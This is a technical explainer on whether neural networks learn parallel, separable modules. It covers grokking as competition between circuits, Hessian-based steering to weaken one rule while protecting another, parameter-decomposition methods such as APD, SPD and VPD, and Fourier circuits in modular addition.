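where diag(**p**) is a matrix with the probabilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This expression is generally not zero. It vanishes if the network is completely certain of one answer, or if one of the modules can only raise or lower all the logits equally. It can also cancel out for particular weights or when averaged over the training data. The *Hessian*, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, will therefore usually link modules that have no parts in common.

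With only two possible answers, the expression for one weight from each module becomes

p(1 − p) × (effect of A's weight on the margin) × (effect of B's weight on the margin),

where p is the probability of the correct answer. If both weights raise the margin, the product is positive, so strengthening B reduces the pressure on A to grow. This is why an equal partner cut a module's error signal (the slope of the loss) from 0.119 to 0.018 in the earlier example.

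This difference adds up over training. Suppose a module's margin starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to its error signal. The module reaches a margin of 2 after 8.4 units of time if it trains alone, and after 28.8 units if an identical module starts at the same time. If it starts after another module has reached a margin of 4, its initial error signal is 0.018 instead of 0.5.

So the rule a network learns first slows the learning of the second but doesn't stop it. With this loss, the error signal never quite reaches zero, which helps explain why networks can keep learning a redundant rule after the first already gives the right answers.

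The coupling also varies from example to example. Where the first rule gives a wrong answer with a margin of −2, the error signal is 0.881, so the second rule gets its strongest training on the first rule's mistakes. Truly ambiguous data contain few such examples. They are common when a dataset combines a rule with isolated facts that the rule can't predict, which *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies. Training on such data continues to favor keeping both solutions.

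### Grokking as a competition

Some small networks learn to answer their training examples perfectly but do badly on new ones. After much more training, they abruptly start getting the new ones right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. It lets them watch one solution replace another, since both fit the training data.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied grokking in networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the label was the product of three of them. The network was trained on 1,000 examples and had to learn which three numbers determined the label. At various points in training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights to find the smallest group that still gave the same predictions as the whole network. This group was large before grokking, but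 afterwards it contained only six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

The average weights of these few neurons were similar to those of other neurons until shortly before the improvement, when they grew rapidly and the weights of most other neurons shrank. Merrill and colleagues described this as competition between two largely separate subnetworks. Some of their evidence compares the final group with all the remaining neurons, which can't overlap by definition, so the records of individual neurons are more informative. The neurons that dominated during memorization later faded, and neurons that had been nearly inactive took over.

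This is good evidence that two groups of neurons can compete without sharing parts, but weak evidence that networks tend to build parallel modules. The network has only one hidden layer, so no hidden neuron can use another's output, and any two groups of hidden neurons have to run in parallel.

The early solution may also do more than memorize. In a separate experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, the add-and-take-the-remainder task described earlier. Before grokking, the share of new problems it got right matched the share whose reversed version was in the training data (for example, 5 + 3 when it had seen 3 + 5). The network had apparently learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a partial generalization was competing with a complete one.

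### How weight decay shifts the balance

Weight decay, a common addition to the loss, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that weight decay drives grokking by favoring the solution that produces larger logits from smaller weights, which they call the more *efficient* circuit. In their account, the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but forms more slowly.

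Once the network fits its training data, the error signal is small and weight decay shrinks both circuits. This lowers the margins, so the error signal rises again and training rebuilds them. Strengthening the generalizing circuit, which is more efficient, restores more margin for the same added penalty, so strength gradually moves to it from the memorizing circuit. This transfer happens because both circuits contribute to the same logits. If the circuits have separate weights, the penalty doesn't couple them directly, because it is a sum of squares.

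How far the transfer goes depends on how the logits grow with the weights. Suppose that the generalizing circuit adds w_G to the correct logit and the memorizing circuit adds w_M. Let P_G and P_M be the weight norms (the square roots of the sums of squared weights) that the circuits need to add one unit each. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. If the circuits have separate weights, the total penalty is then proportional to

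w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M².

Let P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, and suppose the two contributions must add up to 5. With κ = 1, the penalty is w_G² + 4w_M², which is lowest at w_G = 4 and w_M = 1, where it equals 20, compared with 25 for the generalizing circuit alone. With κ = 2, the penalty is w_G + 4w_M, which is lowest with the generalizing circuit alone. Varma and colleagues likewise showed that the less efficient circuit can either survive at a lower strength or disappear, depending on κ.

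A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each additional training example, but a general rule doesn't, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues compared networks that could only memorize, because their training labels were random, with networks in which nearly all of the output came from the known trigonometric method for modular addition. As the dataset grew, only the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits.

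The theory also correctly predicted that grokking could be reversed. The researchers continued training networks that had learned addition modulo 113 perfectly, but on only a subset of the same examples. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other examples fell to nearly zero. As the theory predicts, the size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion.

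Near the critical size, the two solutions can also coexist at the end of training, but this was rare and seemed to require that they be almost equally efficient. Of 200 runs with slightly more data than the estimated critical size, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on new examples, such as 83%.

Varma and colleagues confirmed some surprising predictions, which strongly supports the efficiency theory. Their experiments provide less evidence about separateness, since the researchers measured efficiency in networks that each contained essentially one solution. The theory is also incomplete, because grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay. The researchers suggested that other tendencies of gradient descent may also favor efficient circuits.

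### Speed and the sudden switch

More recent work has focused on which solution forms first. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorizing the data and generalizing. The measured time to memorize grows exponentially with the amount of information to memorize relative to the network's capacity, so a network that is too small can't memorize its data before it generalizes.

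Smaller networks should also show grokking when there is less training data to memorize, and the results matched this prediction. Grokking began at a network size of about 760,000 parameters when training used 40% of the possible examples, and at about 107,000 when it used 25%. Stronger weight decay shortened the time to generalize. According to the fitted formula, doubling the weight decay would cut that time by about 30%. These are fits to particular experiments, and the accompanying theory doesn't derive all of their constants.

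*In-context learning* means using information in a model's input to do a task, without changing the model's weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar race between memorizing the training tasks and learning a general method for inferring the task from the input. The outcome switched at about 94 training tasks. Near that number, a network either developed the attention head that the general method requires or memorized the tasks, and very few ended up in between. The paper attributes this to a "kinetic competition" between subcircuits, in which the outcome depends on which forms first. Such an abrupt split makes a finished network less likely to contain two strong rules to tune.

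### Strategies that compete and share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that rules can compete even when they depend on the same parts of the network. They trained small transformers with two layers of attention heads. Each input showed two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a third for the model to label. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

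The network can fit these data either by finding the matching character in the input and copying its label, which is in-context learning, or by storing the correct label for each class in its weights. The networks eventually learned a hybrid. They recalled which label went with the third character, but could use that label only if it appeared in the input.

To tell the strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the input. In-context learning, which copies the label of the matching character, and the hybrid strategy then give opposite labels. In-context learning appeared first and dominated early in training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then the hybrid became dominant.

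The two strategies used the same second-layer heads, which find a label in the input and copy it to the output, but differed in the first layer. During in-context learning, the first-layer heads carried information about each character to the label that followed it. As the hybrid strategy took over, each position attended mainly to itself instead.

Singh and colleagues showed this by exchanging weights between different stages of the same training run. They put the final second-layer weights and the weights that compute the logits into earlier versions of the network. Except for versions from the very beginning of training, the networks behaved almost exactly as before, including those that relied on in-context learning. When the researchers froze the first layer partway through training and let the second keep changing, the network's balance of strategies stopped changing. Together, these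 tests are strong evidence that the strategies share the second layer, because the same second-layer weights can serve either one.

The shared heads also helped in-context learning form. Networks struggled to learn from data that only in-context learning could solve, but they learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished training on the original data. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with second layers from networks trained on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Layers taken from roughly 10 million to 32 million sequences into training still made in-context learning possible, while earlier and later ones didn't. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies no longer produced in-context learning.

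Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". They reproduced it in a model with four vectors, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**. In-context learning needs **a**, **b** and **c**, and the hybrid strategy needs **d**, **b** and **c**. Leaving out constants, the loss has the form

(error of in-context learning + μ) × (error of the hybrid strategy) + α‖**a** ⊗ **d**‖².

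Learning **b** and **c** helps both strategies. The last term penalizes having both **a** and **d**, much as the first-layer heads can't easily serve both strategies at once. Because **d** is longer than **a**, the hybrid is slower to learn. But as long as μ is above zero, perfect in-context learning still leaves some loss, and the hybrid eventually replaces it.

In the model, setting μ to zero lets in-context learning survive. Singh and colleagues looked for a change in the data that would have the same effect. In the original task, the matching images were usually different drawings of the same character, which made them harder to match. When they used identical drawings instead, in-context learning persisted, and the same change worked in a larger transformer with 12 layers. The data can therefore determine which strategy lasts, but this isn't independent tuning, because keeping one strategy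 strong also kept the other from taking over. Disabling the second-layer heads that the two strategies share would damage both strategies.

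## Finding modules in the weights

Liu and colleagues obtained their parallel modules by penalizing long connections during training. Vaintrob and Panickssery asked whether ordinary training produces something similar. Because of superposition, they looked for modules among directions in *weight space* rather than among neurons. A direction in weight space is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions, such as adding 0.6 to one weight for every 0.8 added to another.

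### The digit-and-pattern network

Vaintrob and Panickssery generated random patterns of 6 × 6 black and white blocks and gave each a random label from 0 to 9. They enlarged the patterns to match the 28 × 28 pixel images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training image was the pixel-by-pixel average of a digit and a pattern with the same label. The classifier was a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image.

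After training only on these mixtures, the network classified about 95% of mixed images correctly. It also got more than 50% right on plain digits and on plain patterns, where guessing would get about 10%, so it had learned both rules. These scores may understate how well it had learned them, because averaging halves the contrast of each cue and a plain digit therefore looks different from any digit in the training images.

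The digit rule can generalize to new handwriting, but the pattern rule can only be a memorized list because the pattern labels are random. This difference may make the two rules easier to separate than, say, a snout detector and an ear detector in a dog-breed classifier.

For their main experiments, Vaintrob and Panickssery used a modified network with additional pretraining, which gave it high accuracy on plain digits, plain patterns and mixtures. They did this to measure each rule more clearly, but the pretraining could itself have made the rules more separate. Training on plain digits rewards a digit rule that works without any pattern, which the network never needs for ambiguous data. From some quick observations, Vaintrob and Panickssery reported that the network trained only on mixtures seemed to behave similarly, though less interpretably.

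### Weakening one rule while protecting the other

Their method uses the eigenvectors of the Hessian. These are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Near a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about

½λt².

With t = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 if λ is 100 and by only 0.00005 if λ is 0.01. A small change therefore raises the loss most along the *top eigenvectors*, which have the largest eigenvalues.

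Vaintrob and Panickssery computed one Hessian from the loss on plain digits and another from the loss on plain patterns. To weaken the digit rule and keep the pattern rule, the procedure is:

1. Find the top eigenvectors for plain patterns and make them the rows of a matrix V. These are the directions to protect.
2. Choose a top eigenvector v for plain digits. This is a direction that the digit rule needs.
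3. Subtract from v whatever part of it lies along the protected directions.
4. Move the weights along what remains.

The change in the weights is

Δθ = t(I − VᵀV)v,

where I is the identity matrix and t sets the size of the step. The product Vv measures how far v extends along each protected direction, and multiplying by Vᵀ converts those measurements back into a vector of weights. Subtracting that vector from v leaves the part perpendicular to everything in V.

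Suppose a network has only three weights and we want to protect the direction (1, 0, 0). If v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the formula sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves (0, 0.8, 0). If v is (1, 0, 0), nothing remains, so the method can't weaken one rule without harming the other.

Partial overlap also makes steering less effective. In the first case, suppose v is the only direction in which the unwanted rule's loss curves. A step of t(0, 0.8, 0) moves the weights only 0.64t along v. The damage to the unwanted rule grows with the square of that distance, so it is about 41% of what the same t would do without protection. We can compensate with a larger t, but curvature is a reliable guide only for small steps.

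Vaintrob and Panickssery steered the network to weaken the digit rule while protecting the pattern rule, and also did the reverse. Each time, the loss was highest on images whose rule they had targeted, lowest on images whose rule they had protected, and in between on mixed images. Accuracy showed the opposite order. They could therefore weaken either rule much more than the other. They didn't report strengthening one rule while keeping the other the same.

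They also noticed that the loss on mixed images was lower than the average of the other two losses, and suggested that this might be a trace of a preference for simple solutions. The convex shape of the loss function could explain it without any such preference. Suppose the margin is 4 on a plain pattern and −2 on a plain digit, and the margin on their mixture is the average, 1. With two possible answers, the losses on the plain images are 0.018 and 2.127, which average 1.07, but the loss on the mixture is only 0.31. The mixture's loss would also be below the average for any other two unequal margins.

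### Does successful steering show independence?

Vaintrob and Panickssery concluded from these experiments, and from comparing the two sets of eigenvectors, that the two circuits were independent, at least in their top directions. The steering results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the formula protects one rule by construction. A small step perpendicular to all the directions in which a loss curves sharply can't raise that loss much, whether or not the network has modules. The test of independence is therefore how much the step can still damage the other rule.

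Repeating the steering without step 3 would be a useful control. If moving along v leaves the pattern rule intact without protection, the two rules already depend on different directions. If the pattern rule degrades without protection but not with it, the rules overlap, and the formula avoids the overlap.

Directly comparing the two sets of eigenvectors also requires a baseline, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between a direction and a protected space can be defined as the squared length of the direction's projection onto that space. A random direction has an average overlap of k/n with a k-dimensional space in n dimensions, which is 0.05% for 50 protected directions in a network of 100,000 weights. A measured overlap of 1% would be 20 times the chance level, even though it looks negligible.

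Top eigenvectors are far from random, so random directions are also an incomplete baseline. One could also compare the eigenvectors for two random halves of the plain digits, which should overlap heavily because the network uses the same rule on both. If the overlap between digits and patterns is close to chance and far below the overlap between the halves, the rules depend on different directions.

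Even then, the rules may share a mechanism. For example, a network might multiply its input by a shared weight c, then use two more weights, a and b, to turn the result into digit evidence ac and pattern evidence bc. Each target is 1, and each loss is half the squared error. With the weights listed in the order a, b, c, if a = b = c = 1, the digit loss curves only along (1, 0, 1) and the pattern loss curves only along (0, 1, 1). These directions overlap by 25%.

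Now let c = 10 and a = b = 0.1. The network computes the same outputs, but the directions are (10, 0, 0.1) and (0, 10, 0.1), and their overlap is about one hundred-millionth. In both versions, setting c to zero destroys both rules. So low overlap can support independent tuning, here by adjusting a or b, but it doesn't show that the rules run in parallel modules. The overlap also depends on how weight size is divided between layers, even when the outputs stay the same.

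Comparing only the steepest directions can also miss much of a rule's sensitivity. Suppose a rule has ten directions with eigenvalue 10 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.1. The eigenvalues in each group add up to 100, so a random change to the weights would, on average, do as much damage through the thousand flatter directions as through the ten steep ones. A comparison of the top ten would miss half of the rule's sensitivity. The Hessian also describes the loss only near the current weights, so it gives little information about steps large enough to break a rule.

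These gaps matter for Vaintrob and Panickssery's strongest claim. They expected their ablation to damage all parts of the unwanted circuit by similar amounts on average, leaving no hidden part to cause strange behavior on unfamiliar inputs. A high loss on plain digits doesn't establish this, because the network might still detect digits accurately but send the evidence to the wrong logits. One could test for this by retraining the steered network on a few plain digits to see whether the rule returns unusually fast.

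They promised a more technical post that would define independence and make their geometric picture precise, but they do not appear to have published it. Their conclusion therefore rests on the comparison of top directions in this one classifier.

### Searching for modules without knowing the rules

Hessian steering needs a set of plain images for each rule, so the researcher has to guess the rules in advance. Vaintrob and Panickssery also tried to find modules using less information. When they knew only the pattern rule, they ablated it to find directions belonging to the digit rule. This worked reasonably well, but not as well as using both sets of images.

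Without either set, one might hope to take the top eigenvectors for the mixed images and sort them into digit directions and pattern directions. This doesn't work, partly because a shared loss couples even separate modules. The coupling can be tiny and still scramble the eigenvectors. Suppose each of two modules has one important weight, both with curvature 1, and the coupling between them is 0.01. The Hessian is

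| | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight in A** | 1 | 0.01 |
| **Weight in B** | 0.01 | 1 |

and its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each combines the two modules equally. Any coupling above zero would give the same eigenvectors as long as the two curvatures were equal. Two rules of similar strength are therefore especially hard to separate in this way.

Vaintrob and Panickssery's alternative was a "sphere search", which uses a second neural network built on top of the first. It pushes the weights away from the trained solution along certain Hessian eigenvectors. This puts pressure on all the modules until, at some distance, one breaks while the others still work. One can then identify the directions that belong to the broken module.

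They demonstrated the search on a network trained to do modular addition, whose modules were already recognizable. In the first layer, each module arranged the numbers roughly in a circle. After 10 units of movement, all four modules shown still looked like circles. After 15 units, one had broken. Moving further damaged it more, and eventually the network settled into another stable configuration.

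The demonstration is striking, but modular addition is an unusually favorable case because the experimenters already knew what an intact module looked like, so they could confirm that the search had broken only one. They had also failed many times in other settings before the search worked. They called the results on the digit-and-pattern network promising but not definitive. They expected the sphere search to extend to medium-sized image classifiers, but considered it the part of their work least likely to generalize to large models. No full explanation of the algorithm seems to have appeared, which makes it hard for others to test.

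Finding Hessian eigenvectors also takes a lot of compute. By their rough estimate, the compute needed grows with the square of the number of weights, while training compute grows linearly. They suggested analyzing large models one layer at a time, but hadn't tried this.

They hoped a developer could run a low-compute version of the search throughout training and ablate any dangerous rule as soon as it appeared. They didn't believe this simple scheme would be enough to make an AI system safe, and said they could think of about a dozen objections. They were more confident that the search could help researchers divide networks into understandable parts.

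### Decomposing all the weights

Since 2025, other researchers have pursued that goal by dividing a network's entire set of weights into components. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It writes the weights as a sum,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where each component P is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. Two components can therefore use the same neurons, or even change the same weight, and still be distinct directions.

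There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so APD searches for components that meet three conditions:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** on any given input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as few layers, and as few independent directions within each layer, as possible.

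To enforce minimality, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and penalizes any difference from the original output. Unlike Hessian steering, APD doesn't require separate data for each rule.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network compresses 40 input features into a layer with 10 dimensions and then reconstructs them, so the features have to share neurons. APD found a component for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.996, where 1 is perfect) but were about 6% too short.

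In a harder case, a network with 50 neurons approximated 100 functions. For each input x, it had to compute x + ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each function used several neurons, which also helped compute other functions. APD again found a component for each function, and it also mostly succeeded when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

To test whether these components could be removed separately, Braun and colleagues repeatedly ablated half of them. The output usually changed little when they spared the components responsible for the current input, but the error rose sharply when they ablated those components too. Some components also carried part of a second function, so removing them damaged that function as well. Most functions in this toy network could be removed separately, even though they shared many neurons.

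APD was impractical for larger networks because each component is as large as the whole network. The researcher also has to choose how many components should be active at once, and the results were very sensitive to that choice.

### Testing components by random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems with a method called SPD, which splits each weight matrix into *rank-one* pieces. Each piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, so it takes far less memory than a copy of the whole network. Groups of pieces can later form larger components.

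SPD also replaces APD's gradient estimates with actual ablations. For each input, a small trained function gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays intact. One with importance 0.95 loses at most 5% of its strength, and one with importance 0 can lose any amount. The training penalizes changes in the network's output, and also penalizes high importance. A piece should therefore receive high importance only if the output depends on it.

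This condition is stricter than the one behind Hessian steering, which considers small changes near the trained weights. SPD requires the output to stay about the same when the pieces it labels unimportant are partly or completely removed, in many random combinations. *Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, another method from 2025, is closer to the Hessian approach. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method looks for sparsely active directions by reconstructing gradients on individual examples, not the weights themselves.

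SPD recovered the directions in the feature-squeezing networks almost perfectly, and their lengths to within about 3%. In the network that computes 100 functions, APD had divided both the weights leading into the neurons and the weights leading out of them into about 100 components each. SPD divided the incoming weights similarly, but found that the outgoing weights acted as a single block that was active for every function. Bushnaq and colleagues attributed APD's different result to a poor choice of the number of active components.

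If SPD is right, the functions have separate input mechanisms but share an output mechanism, so they aren't fully separate modules. The disagreement also shows how much the number of modules found can depend on the method. Even within SPD, too strong a penalty on importance split the outgoing block into roughly one piece per function, and results for the networks with several layers varied with the random seed. In these toy networks, the researchers could compare the result with mechanisms they mostly understood in advance, which is rarely possible in a large model.

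### Decomposing language models

The largest network that researchers have decomposed almost completely in this way is a small language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and decomposed 24 of its weight matrices, all except those that convert words to and from the model's internal representation. Of the 38,912 rank-one pieces they allowed, about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text, about 2% of those in use.

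The VPD method adds adversarial ablations to SPD's random ones. It uses an optimization procedure to search for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changes the output most, then trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. Random ablation could easily miss such a combination. If damage occurred only when 20 particular pieces all fell below half strength, random ablation would find it about once in a million attempts.

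If a decomposition isn't tested on combinations of components, it can reproduce a network's outputs without revealing anything about its mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case with a different component for each training example, built to give the right output on that example, plus one extra component that makes them all sum to the original weights. This decomposition would be a lookup table, and adding other examples' components back in would ruin its answers.

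VPD only partly meets its own standard. Random ablation of unimportant pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, and removing every piece with zero importance raised it to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Adversarial ablation, which searches for a harmful combination of ablations, did much more damage. The KL divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so pieces labeled unimportant could together completely change the model's predictions.

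Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many unused parts. Their argument is reasonable if the goal is to understand typical behavior. But to remove a harmful rule completely, one would need to know that the remaining parts couldn't reproduce it on some unusual input, and this decomposition can't guarantee that.

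A single piece also sometimes seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was positive or negative. Strengthening or weakening such a piece would change both.

Larger models have so far required a different objective. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) decomposed individual weight matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. They trained each component to switch on with one feature of the model's internal activity. The active components had to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the method didn't have to trace effects through the later layers.

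In one test, a language model was given four texts on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and had to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 Google model, it was right 62% of the time for the new method's components and 20% for VPD's, no better than guessing. VPD's components also tended to be active on the same words.

These results suggest that VPD doesn't scale easily, although the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. The results don't show that the new components are more independent. Cao and colleagues call them "causally editable", but they left out VPD's ablation losses after getting mixed or negative results with them. Their training therefore doesn't directly require that one component can be removed without disturbing the others, and a component with a clear meaning can still affect other behavior.

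### Changing one component

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to change one behavior of their small language model by hand. They chose a component in the third layer that helps complete text emoticons, and changed its output so that the model would put the letter "o" after an opening character such as a colon. This made "o" more likely in the intended places.

They compared the manual edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a weight matrix. The training rewarded the letter "o" in the right place and penalized changes to predictions for the 20 tokens (words or parts of words) on either side. With only 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed these nearby predictions less than the edit, but it didn't beat the edit across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it was better on both measures.

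The experiment provides some evidence that a component can be tuned with limited side effects. With enough examples, LoRA training was more selective than the manual edit, but Bushnaq and colleagues had used the component to choose those examples. They also hadn't optimized the manual edit, so a better one might match LoRA. They called the investigation very preliminary and the example cherry-picked, since they had chosen a behavior that seemed to have a few components of its own.

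Predicting emoticons is also quite different from choosing between two rules that give the same answer. Redundant rules are a particular problem for SPD and VPD. In the earlier example, two modules each add 2 to the correct answer's margin. Removing one lowers the probability of that answer from 98% to 88%, a KL divergence of only 0.07. Removing both lowers it to 50%, a divergence of 0.60. If the penalty for labeling a second module important exceeds the small loss of accuracy from removing it, the decomposition will label only one module important, although the network uses both.

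Grouping the pieces could cause the opposite error. SPD's proposed method is to combine pieces that tend to be active together. On the mixed images, a digit detector and the matching pattern detector are always active together, so this method could merge them. Plain digits and plain patterns would help avoid both errors, because each activates only one of the rules. But a researcher who supplies those images has already guessed the rules.

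## Parallel circuits in modular addition

Vaintrob and Panickssery's sphere search broke one module in a network trained on modular addition while the others kept working. Researchers understand this task better than almost any other that networks learn, and a network that solves it often contains several circuits doing the same job in parallel. These networks are therefore useful for studying what parallel modules look like and what happens when one is removed.

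### Adding on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers, a and b, and taking the remainder after dividing by a number p, usually a prime. For example, 7 + 9 modulo 11 is 5. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols and computes a logit for each of the p possible answers.

The solution that networks typically learn uses waves. Pick a whole number k, the *frequency*, and place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of their sum, and going past the top of the circle has the same effect as taking the remainder. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

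cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. The parts of the network that compute one such wave form a *Fourier circuit*. Frequencies k and p − k give the same scores, so there are (p − 1)/2 different waves to choose from.

Here are the scores of three waves for 7 + 9 modulo 11. The last column adds the unrounded values.

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
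|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 1.11 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.42 | −0.65 | −0.96 | −1.20 |
| 2 and 8 | −0.14 | −0.96 | 0.42 | −0.69 |
| 1 and 9 | −0.65 | −0.14 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 0 and 10 | −0.96 | 0.84 | −0.65 | −0.77 |

At frequency 1, 5 scores highest, but 4 and 6 score only 0.16 lower. The closest runners-up are 0 and 10 at frequency 2, and 1 and 9 at frequency 3. Because the runners-up differ between frequencies, adding the scores puts 5 ahead of every other answer by at least 1.89.

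Combining the three waves helps even when the correct logit stays the same. If we use only the frequency 1 wave and multiply it by 5, the correct logit is 5 and the network gives the right answer a probability of 49.5%. If we use all three waves and multiply each by 5/3, the correct logit is still 5, but the probability is 90%.

With a single frequency, the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer shrinks as p grows, and at p = 59 it is only 0.006. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable lead grows only logarithmically with p. By their formula, five randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving a lead of more than 0.5 at p = 59. A network can learn to use a single frequency, but they found that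 this rarely happens.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two ways a network can compute such a wave. Both start by placing each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p.

The *Clock*, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, multiplies the coordinates of the two points:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

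with a similar formula for the sine. This gives the point for a + b, and the network compares it with the point for each candidate answer. The attention mechanism of a transformer can do the multiplication.

The *Pizza* averages the two points instead. The midpoint lies on a line through the center of the circle, and the direction of that line depends only on a + b. The network therefore has to work out which slice of the disc the midpoint is in, which it can do with absolute values and no multiplication. The score for answer c is

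|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is a weakness because it is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is then close to the center, where all the slices meet. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though their sums are different. With p = 59 and frequency 1, the factor is 0.03 for two numbers that differ by 29, so the wave carries almost no information about their sum. At frequency 2, the factor is 0.999 for the same pair. A pizza circuit can therefore handle pairs that a pizza circuit with a different frequency handles poorly.

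Zhong and colleagues saw this in a transformer with its attention held constant, which makes multiplication difficult. When they kept only one of its circles, accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero for some differences between a and b. Keeping the six directions with the most variance, which form three circles, raised accuracy to 91.4%. In a transformer with ordinary attention, three circles were enough for 100% accuracy, and accuracy with one circle didn't depend on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues concluded that a network can run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel and correct their errors by combining them.

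The copies weren't equally important. The constant-attention network had three main circles, each with a companion that worked best on the pairs where the main circle was weakest. According to a footnote, the three main circles by themselves reached 99.7% accuracy, while the three companions by themselves reached 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspected that the companions had been useful early in training and that weight decay later reduced their role.

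They also gradually varied the strength of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. They suggested that networks near the boundary might use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Such a hybrid would be a more interesting kind of parallelism than several copies of one method, but they didn't demonstrate one.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues later disputed that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms, arguing that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each frequency still picks out a set of regularly spaced plausible answers, and the correct answer is the one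 that appears in every set.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claim more specifically that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They grouped the neurons of a layer by frequency and examined the shape traced by each group's activity over all pairs of inputs. In transformers with constant attention and with ordinary attention, the shape was the Pizza's disc, even in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, where two directions explained more than 99% of the variance. The input pairs that activated neurons most strongly also had very similar distributions in the two types of transformer, across 703 trained networks of each type.

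This is convincing evidence that the first steps are alike, but the outputs can still differ. Zhong and colleagues scored networks from 0 to 1 on how little the correct logit depends on the distance between a and b. Their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. The two networks could share a geometry in the first layer and still process it differently afterwards.

Both sides of the dispute describe a network as having a separate circuit for each frequency. They disagree about whether those circuits are of one kind or two, so the dispute has limited bearing on whether the network contains parallel modules.

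### Are the frequencies learned independently?

In a simple enough network, the circuits don't share neurons. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

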